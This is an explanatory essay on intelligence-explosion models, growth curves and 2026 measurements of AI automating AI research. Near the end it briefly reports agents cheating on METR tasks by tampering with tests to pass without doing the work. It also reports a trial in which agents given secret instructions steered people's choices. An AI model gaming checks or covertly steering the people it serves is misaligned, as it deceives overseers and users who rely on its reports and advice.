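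The first assumption is that more people have more ideas. Any number of people can also use the same idea at once, so an invention is worth more in a larger population. If one farmer works out a better way to store grain, a million others can copy it without taking anything from the first. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: technology determines how many people the land can feed, and any extra food soon leads to a larger population. Together, the assumptions form a loop in which more people produce more ideas, which produce more food, which supports more people. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, doubling the population also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long, as in the 1960 formula.

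Kremer found that the historical record broadly supports the prediction. He also found that, among societies with no possibility of technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This test is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a single upward trend. Jones (1999) supports the Malthusian assumption in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, noting that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years even though technology improved and population grew enormously.

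The data are thin, however. Kremer's series goes back a million years, but Hanson (2000) reports that it relies on three estimates for dates before 10,000 BC. The relation between population size and growth is also rough. It shows up over ten thousand years but can disappear for a thousand. According to the figures in DeLong (1998), population grew by an average of about 0.12% a year between 1000 BC and the year 1, from 50 million to 170 million. Over the next thousand years it grew by only about 0.04% a year, although there were more people to have ideas.

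According to DeLong, Kremer's proportionality held until about 1950. The demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that follows as countries grow richer, ended it. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. More people still had more ideas, and ideas still produced more wealth, but the wealth went into higher living standards instead of more people.

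Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same break to explain why world output has grown faster and faster over the last 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. During the long acceleration, a rise in output increased the stocks of labour, capital and technology. After the transition, it no longer increased the stock of labour.

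Von Foerster and his co-authors correctly identified the birth rate as the variable that mattered. They proposed holding the human population steady with a "peoplo-stat", which in 1960 would have meant cutting the average family to just above two children, and they thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. Birth rates have since fallen most of the way to that level without any worldwide control mechanism.

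This history matters for AI because AI might repair the broken link. If money can buy computers that do research, wealth can again produce more researchers without anyone having more children. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, remark that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software just as the date predicted in 1960 arrives. The old population curve can't confirm that hypothesis, but it does show that a loop of this kind operated for a very long time and stopped when one link failed.

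### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil used the history of technology to arrive at a different sort of curve. He set out his law of accelerating returns in a 2001 essay and then in *The Singularity Is Near*. The law starts from the core claim of the accelerating change school, that new technology helps produce more technology. Kurzweil adds that success attracts money and talent, which speed up progress further.

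The strongest evidence concerns computing. By Kurzweil's count, the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled every three years in the first half of the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by about 2000. When the doubling time keeps shrinking like this, growth can be doubly exponential. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. This supports Kurzweil on how fast computing improved, but an average can't show whether the improvement was speeding up.

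Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by about 2029 and puts the Singularity in 2045, dates he kept in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Unlike von Foerster's curve, Kurzweil's is still finite on the predicted date, as he seems to have intended. It is doubly exponential, and the Oxford researcher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a curve has no vertical asymptote. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

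The date therefore depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose. If capacity doubled once a year, a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the Singularity forward by about ten years, and the curve gives no reason to prefer either threshold. The curve also measures only computing power, and Thorstad's examples showed that more computing power need not bring a proportional gain in what machines can do.

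Kurzweil's wider claim is that evolution and technology have been accelerating together since life began. To support it, he plotted milestones such as the first cells, the first humans, farming, printing and the computer. The gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. The best-known critic of this chart is the physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled much of the data behind it. One of his complaints was about what counts as a milestone. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list of milestones can show acceleration even if there was none. For example, it may give the telephone, radio and the computer an entry each but give only one to the spread of farming, which took thousands of years.

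Kurzweil replied that he had used fifteen separate lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that all of them show the same trend. This answers the charge of hand-picking, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of bias towards the recent past, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same moment.

Modis also objected to the shape of the curve. Growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then straightens and levels off. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum. This would be a Singularity only in the inflexion-point sense used earlier, and it would already have passed.

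Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. This has happened several times in computing, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, which is decent evidence that it can happen again. But the next technology may not arrive on time, and a handful of past successes is weak evidence that the chain will last until 2045.

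Kurzweil also made economic forecasts, which are easier to check. In 2005 he wrote that the debt people feared would look small by 2040. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that more than half of that period has passed and asks readers whether any of this feels true. National accounts can provide a better test than readers' impressions.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

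Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as a boundary in computing and AI after which economic growth rises sharply and keeps rising. In his calculations, he set the boundary at growth of 20% a year. His definition is close to Kurzweil's because it concerns the whole economy.

Nordhaus mainly argued that fast progress in computing need not speed up the economy, because people still need food and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information technology can replace those other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, the slowly improving inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually stop making a difference. If it is above 1, the economy shifts towards the input that is improving fastest, and growth accelerates. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity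 at 1.25 and let the technology built into capital improve by 10% a year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades and then soared after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation stayed constant.

An economy on that path should show signs of it well in advance. Nordhaus tested for six such signs in US data up to about 2015. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of the six and adds others. "Capital" in the table means machinery, buildings and software.

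| Sign of an approaching economic singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous; the elasticity is close to 1 | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative; growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century from the critical level | Strong evidence |
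| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Negative | Not tracked, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive, but more than a century away | Two measures mild, one strong |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | Negative | Not tracked yet |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. In July 2026, the Stanford researchers rated two of twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. They had rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition but have since raised that rating to mild.

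The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. The researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level, so a share that has kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Both indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends that began before the current AI boom. These trends fit decades of ordinary computerisation as well as they fit an approaching economic singularity. Output growth and productivity growth, which should eventually change the most, show no break from their past trends.

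Economists disagree about how fast productivity grew in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that US productivity grew by roughly 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate of about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. Even the higher figure is far below Nordhaus's 20%. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in less than four years, compared with 26 years at 2.7%.

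These tests would probably miss the start of an intelligence explosion, which could be under way inside a few companies before it showed up in the national accounts. So the results are evidence against an economic singularity already being under way, but they are much weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, which has to be measured directly.

### Where a fitted curve stops being useful

A good fit can reveal a regime, meaning a stretch of history in which one growth law holds. Von Foerster's curve revealed that population growth had been speeding up in a regular way for two thousand years, and Kremer could then look for the reason.

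No one could tell from the fit when the regime would end, because growth far below a ceiling looks almost the same as growth without one. In the standard S-curve model, a quantity at a hundredth of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than it would without a ceiling. Population estimates that scatter by 7% around their curve are too noisy to show that difference. By the time the slowdown is clear in such data, only a few doublings are left.

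Different curves can also fit the same record. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with a different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 fits the population data reasonably well too. The 1960 formula also fails when run backwards, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Sceptics who extend a curve face the same problem. The 150 years of steady growth in income per person are one regime, and the thousands of years before them, when living standards hardly moved, were another. An observer in 1700 who extended that flat line would have had a far longer trend to rely on than anyone has today, and would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

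## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Instead of fitting a curve to history, people who model self-improving AI start from the mechanism that produces the growth. They write down how one generation of AI helps to build the next, turn that into an equation, and look for numbers to put in it. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is some measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how much faster progress becomes when A doubles.

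### One equation, three kinds of growth

If p is 0, the speed of progress doesn't depend on how good AI is, and A grows linearly. If p is 1/2, doubling A makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. A then grows with the square of time, which is faster than linear growth but slower than exponential growth. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate.

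If p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed at which A grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and the model has a finite-time singularity. The singularity occurs after time 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. The 1960 population curve was almost exactly the case p = 2.

In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, so all three versions start at the same speed.

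| Years elapsed | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

The three columns still have similar values halfway to the blow-up, so someone with rough measurements of A might not be able to tell which column describes their situation.

### Where the exponent comes from

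Most recent models take p from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is, and λ is the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad's comparison with a fishing pond illustrated.

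When people do the research, a rise in A doesn't create more researchers. With a fixed staff, p is therefore 1 − β, which is below 1, and the growth rate falls over time. Full automation changes this. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computing power that each system needs, the same chips can run twice as many systems, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

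p = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because the problems are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The loop resembles the one Kremer described for population, with more efficient software in place of extra food and extra copies of an AI in place of births.

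Ord writes r for the exponent called p here. As defined here, r and p cross the threshold of 1 together but otherwise differ, since p − 1 equals β(r − 1). For instance, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4 but p is 1.2.

In most of these models, A stands for efficiency, so a rise in A means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for what these models describe. He treats them as something like a lower bound, because companies could also use the extra research to make the systems more intelligent.

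### Estimates of the returns ratio

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to today's AI companies. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then produces better systems.

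The workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

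Four things slow the loop: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. The returns ratio, r, describes the first. Researchers can estimate it from historical data without waiting for an automated laboratory. If software efficiency doubles while research effort doubles, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty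 is wide. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies above the threshold, while the other two extend below it, to 0.73 and 0.38.

Chan and colleagues then calculated how fast progress would speed up. Averaging the central estimates gave them λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39. (The returns ratio is also 1.39, a coincidence that comes from β being so close to 1.) They started from a recent estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each one takes about 76% as long as the last:

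4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + … months

Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, there would have been fewer than four doublings in the same 17 months.

This result depends on r staying constant while software becomes about 500 times more efficient on the same chips. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

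The estimated λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it is well above 1, the maximum in most versions of the model. When effort and progress have both grown steadily, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from historical data much better than we can estimate either number. If λ is capped at 1 and r stays at 1.39, β falls to 0.72. The acceleration still happens in the same calculation, but it takes about 23 months instead of 17.

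Taking the equation literally far outside the data creates a more serious problem. With λ at 1.40, a workforce 1,000 times larger would make progress about 16,000 times faster, and software efficiency would double every 12 minutes. Ho and Whitfill object to this use of the model. Jones designed it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it contains no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. Even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

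The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Companies borrow ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly than in industry, and counting that effort would raise r. But computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the gain credited to software may have come from larger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r might therefore be lower than the record suggests. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one.

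For their other estimate, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers. On a logarithmic scale, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, staff by 0.85 and computing by 1.3. If computing makes up two thirds of the research input, the total input grew by about 1.15 a year, which puts r at roughly 0.96. The choice of method is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

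### Computing power and data

The calculation that gave 17 months treats research as only thinking. Researchers also run experiments, which need computing power, and in an explosion driven by software alone the number of chips stays the same. Ho and Whitfill show that this limit could stop the explosion. If 1% more computing power raises research output by two thirds of a per cent, 1% more labour raises it by only the remaining third. The effective returns are then a third of r, which reduces the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low to sustain the loop.

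This correction assumes that researchers can partly replace experiments with thought. Chan and colleagues rely here mainly on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which tried to measure how far this is possible. It used the elasticity of substitution, which is also central to Nordhaus's tests, but applied it to computing power and research labour.

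Above 1, careful planning can replace additional experiments, and the condition for an explosion is λ > β, as before. Below 1, the fixed stock of computing power caps research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find over time. But human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

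The data comprise 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that responds to such a change by shifting heavily towards computing suggests that the two inputs can replace each other fairly easily. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well within the range that allows an intelligence explosion.

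Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Because those models kept growing, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

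The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is the key input in the second estimate. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

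The main question is whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, better software both lets the same chips run more AI researchers and reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If useful tests have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, the second benefit disappears, because the same improvements also let companies train more powerful models, which need larger tests.

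Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs to large ones. But the improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and check, according to Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI about research by a University of Chicago team. To test the matter directly, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

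A shortage of computing power could also limit an acceleration but still leave it large. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson with nearly the same title as Whitfill and Wu's study, considers an elasticity of about 0.83, which rules out a finite-time singularity. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. With an elasticity close to zero, the same researchers would hardly speed it up at all. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 settles whether a finite-time singularity is possible, but how far below 1 it is matters just as much for the intelligence explosion.

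Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around this by training models on their own attempts, which a computer can check. AI research shares some of this advantage, because a system can change a training method and test whether it works better. Progress in biology may depend more on laboratory work, where feedback is slow and expensive.

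### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The returns ratio describes what happens after AI has taken over all of AI research. Before that, the tasks left to people could delay the rest. Chan and colleagues had only indirect evidence about this delay. They cite a theoretical result by Davidson and three co-authors that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody had data on which tasks would be hard to automate or how much they would matter.

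A month later, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, quantified a version of the problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

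Capability and efficiency each have their own returns ratio, and an explosion requires both ratios to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability ratio at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate uses the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the non-profit METR, the time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The capability estimate also relies on an assumption about how many very long tasks AI research contains.

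Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress, but in none of the slowest fifth. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements would be unusually valuable.

The model behind the 49% covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking, so the figure is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training, and either could stop an explosion that the model allows. But it does weaken the objection that an explosion requires AI to take over every research task. In Tadepalli's model AI never does so, and an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

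Citing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Chan and colleagues judge that automation doesn't yet raise research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close to that threshold.

### When each round takes time

The largest training runs can last three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and better methods make training faster. But Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time this could save.

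Including the delay between one AI system and the next drastically changes the mathematics. The equation dA/dt = kA^p is continuous, so every tiny gain in A speeds up research immediately. In reality, a system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build the next one. Ord therefore modelled self-improvement as a series of separate rounds, each lasting one generation time, and worked out what a finite-time singularity would then require.

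Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Halving the time each round is quick enough. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their sum eventually passes any limit.

The only other requirement is that A eventually passes every level, which adding the same small amount each round would achieve. If generation times don't shrink fast enough, no improvement per round, however large, can compensate.

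Solomonoff's speed explosion from 1985 meets both conditions. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because people can't build and test a new generation any faster. The first four rounds are the same as before, and every later round takes three months.

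| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |
| 6 | no value | 8,192 |
| 10 | no value | about 537 million |

The singularity is gone, but speed now grows 16-fold every year, rather than every eight years as it did at the original pace. If each round also multiplied A by a larger factor than the last, growth would be faster than any exponential but still finite on every date. Ord considers this kind of accelerating growth without a singularity the normal result of a strong feedback loop whose rounds take time.

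It seems very likely that each round of improvement takes some minimum time. A loop that improves AI can take decades (a new way of making chips), months (a better way of training a large model) or seconds (changes to the software around a model). Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the system changes, so they can't sustain an intelligence explosion on their own.

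Li and colleagues obtained a similar result in October 2026 using Chan and colleagues' numbers. With p at 1.39 and an initial growth rate that corresponds to doubling every 4.5 months, the continuous model blows up after about 16.7 months. (If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months.) When they added a fixed delay before better AI joins the research workforce, the model no longer blew up, however short the delay and whatever the value of r.

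If the delay is three months, the number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had improved 16-fold, or four doublings, would be 256 times better than at the start after another 6.4 months, and about 65,000 times better 6.4 months after that. The proof doesn't cover a loop that also has a second, instantaneous form of feedback, but it is hard to think of an important step in AI research that takes no time.

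The date of 16.7 months is also much less definite than it looks. Li and colleagues made improvements arrive at random and left out the delay. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the blow-up falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each one doubles A, that range widens to 9.7–31.9 months.

Uncertainty about r matters more. Using one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, Li and colleagues found a 26% chance that r is too low for any blow-up. In the other cases, the median wait was 17.3 months, but 15% of waits were longer than five years. They call all these numbers illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

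They also asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Their imaginary observer sees every improvement as it arrives, which is far better information than anyone really has. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them for a test with a 5% error rate. That takes about 6.6 months and leaves ten months before the blow-up. If each improvement doubles A, nine are enough, but on average fewer than two months remain after the ninth arrives.

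### Which definitions survive

Ord expects something to stop the growth before A becomes infinite, as do nearly all the writers Sandberg surveyed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts an S-shaped curve. Each of the other definitions therefore has to be checked separately.

An intelligence explosion can happen without A becoming infinite. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster while A is still finite, and a three-month delay would slow the process but not prevent that speedup. An explosion can happen even if p is not above 1. If automation gave AI research a single, permanent tenfold speedup, and growth then kept the same shape as before, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, which Ord considers enough to be dangerous.

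Kurzweil's definition is not weakened either, because Li and colleagues found the doubly exponential growth he describes when they included a delay. But his definition also requires human life to change, and these equations describe only AI research.

Whether AI reaches superintelligence and Vinge's event horizon depends on how high A rises and what A measures. If A measures efficiency, a company could have a huge number of cheap AI researchers that are no more intelligent than the first ones. Even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at work whose results nobody can reliably score.

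Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. The average time between a system's mistakes, for example, becomes infinite once the system stops making them, even if it can do only one simple kind of task.

The inflexion-point definition works best, because any growth that speeds up and later levels off must have a moment when it is fastest. Ord thinks an explosion might start at the pace of human research, accelerate as the rounds of self-improvement get shorter, settle into much faster exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The inflexion-point Singularity would then come after the intelligence explosion, when AI had already gained most of its speed.

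## Measurements of AI doing AI research

The mathematical models require data from inside the companies that build AI, and some of that data became public during 2026. It covers successive stages of the loop: how long a task AI can finish, how much of a company's research it does, how much faster people work when they use it, and how quickly the company's AI models improve. A large change at one stage can produce only a small change at the next.

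### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons measure the first stage. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that can use a computer and work through many steps on their own. The agents succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. METR fits a curve to this relationship, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

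A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are. An agent with that horizon might spend only ten minutes on a task that takes a person two hours, and it would fail such tasks about half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
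| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table, and METR's March correction lowers recent values by up to 20%. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. The January table gives a doubling time of about three months since 2024, and later estimates are closer to four.

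*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, recommends METR's chart to anyone with time to follow only one indicator. But the chart uses a 50% success rate, which is low for work that nobody will check. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at that rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%.

METR also has too few long tasks. It considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, so the last row of the table gives only a lower bound. Adding longer tasks is slow because METR has to time people doing them, and timing a month-long task takes a month.

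METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test. Such a run counts as a failure if the question is whether the agent could do useful research. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 24, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

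### How much of the work AI does

AI companies publish their own figures on the next stage. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By November, Anthropic was crediting its Claude models with more than 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

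Lines of code are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure the quality of the ideas behind them. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts research work into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task while people direct them closely and put the pieces together. At the fifth, "AI leads", agents complete most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the work.

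Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the "collaborates" level, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. These figures can also rise without Claude gaining any new ability, because a task may move up a level when a researcher stops giving detailed instructions.

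OpenAI uses a different measure, the "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building one. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a given system meets it.

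In November, OpenAI published success rates in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The table lists them beside the other indicators.

| Company | What it measures | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 90% (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
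| OpenAI | Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 0.5 (May 2026) | 5.7 (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Success without help on tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Success without help on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

Each company reported its own figures, and the two companies used no measure in common. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so comparing them doesn't show which company has automated more.

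The amount of agent work at OpenAI grew much faster than its quality. Agent time per researcher rose elevenfold in five months, while success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven. Pistillo and colleagues warn that counts of code and agent hours risk measuring quantity over quality, a phrase they take from Anthropic.

### Where the agents fall short

Success rates varied widely between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the last two figures, along with OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learned to assign agents the tasks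 they do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people.

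Such answers may overstate how independently people decide. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants' AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. A person with the final say on a research direction can still mostly approve what the agent proposes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out entire studies. The agents worked on two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models have since appeared, but the outcome fits OpenAI staff's reports that agents write code more reliably than they judge research.

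On the other side, Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. They also cite work in which, in some situations, AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But they report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The abilities needed for research are improving at different speeds, and the slow ones could hold back the rest.

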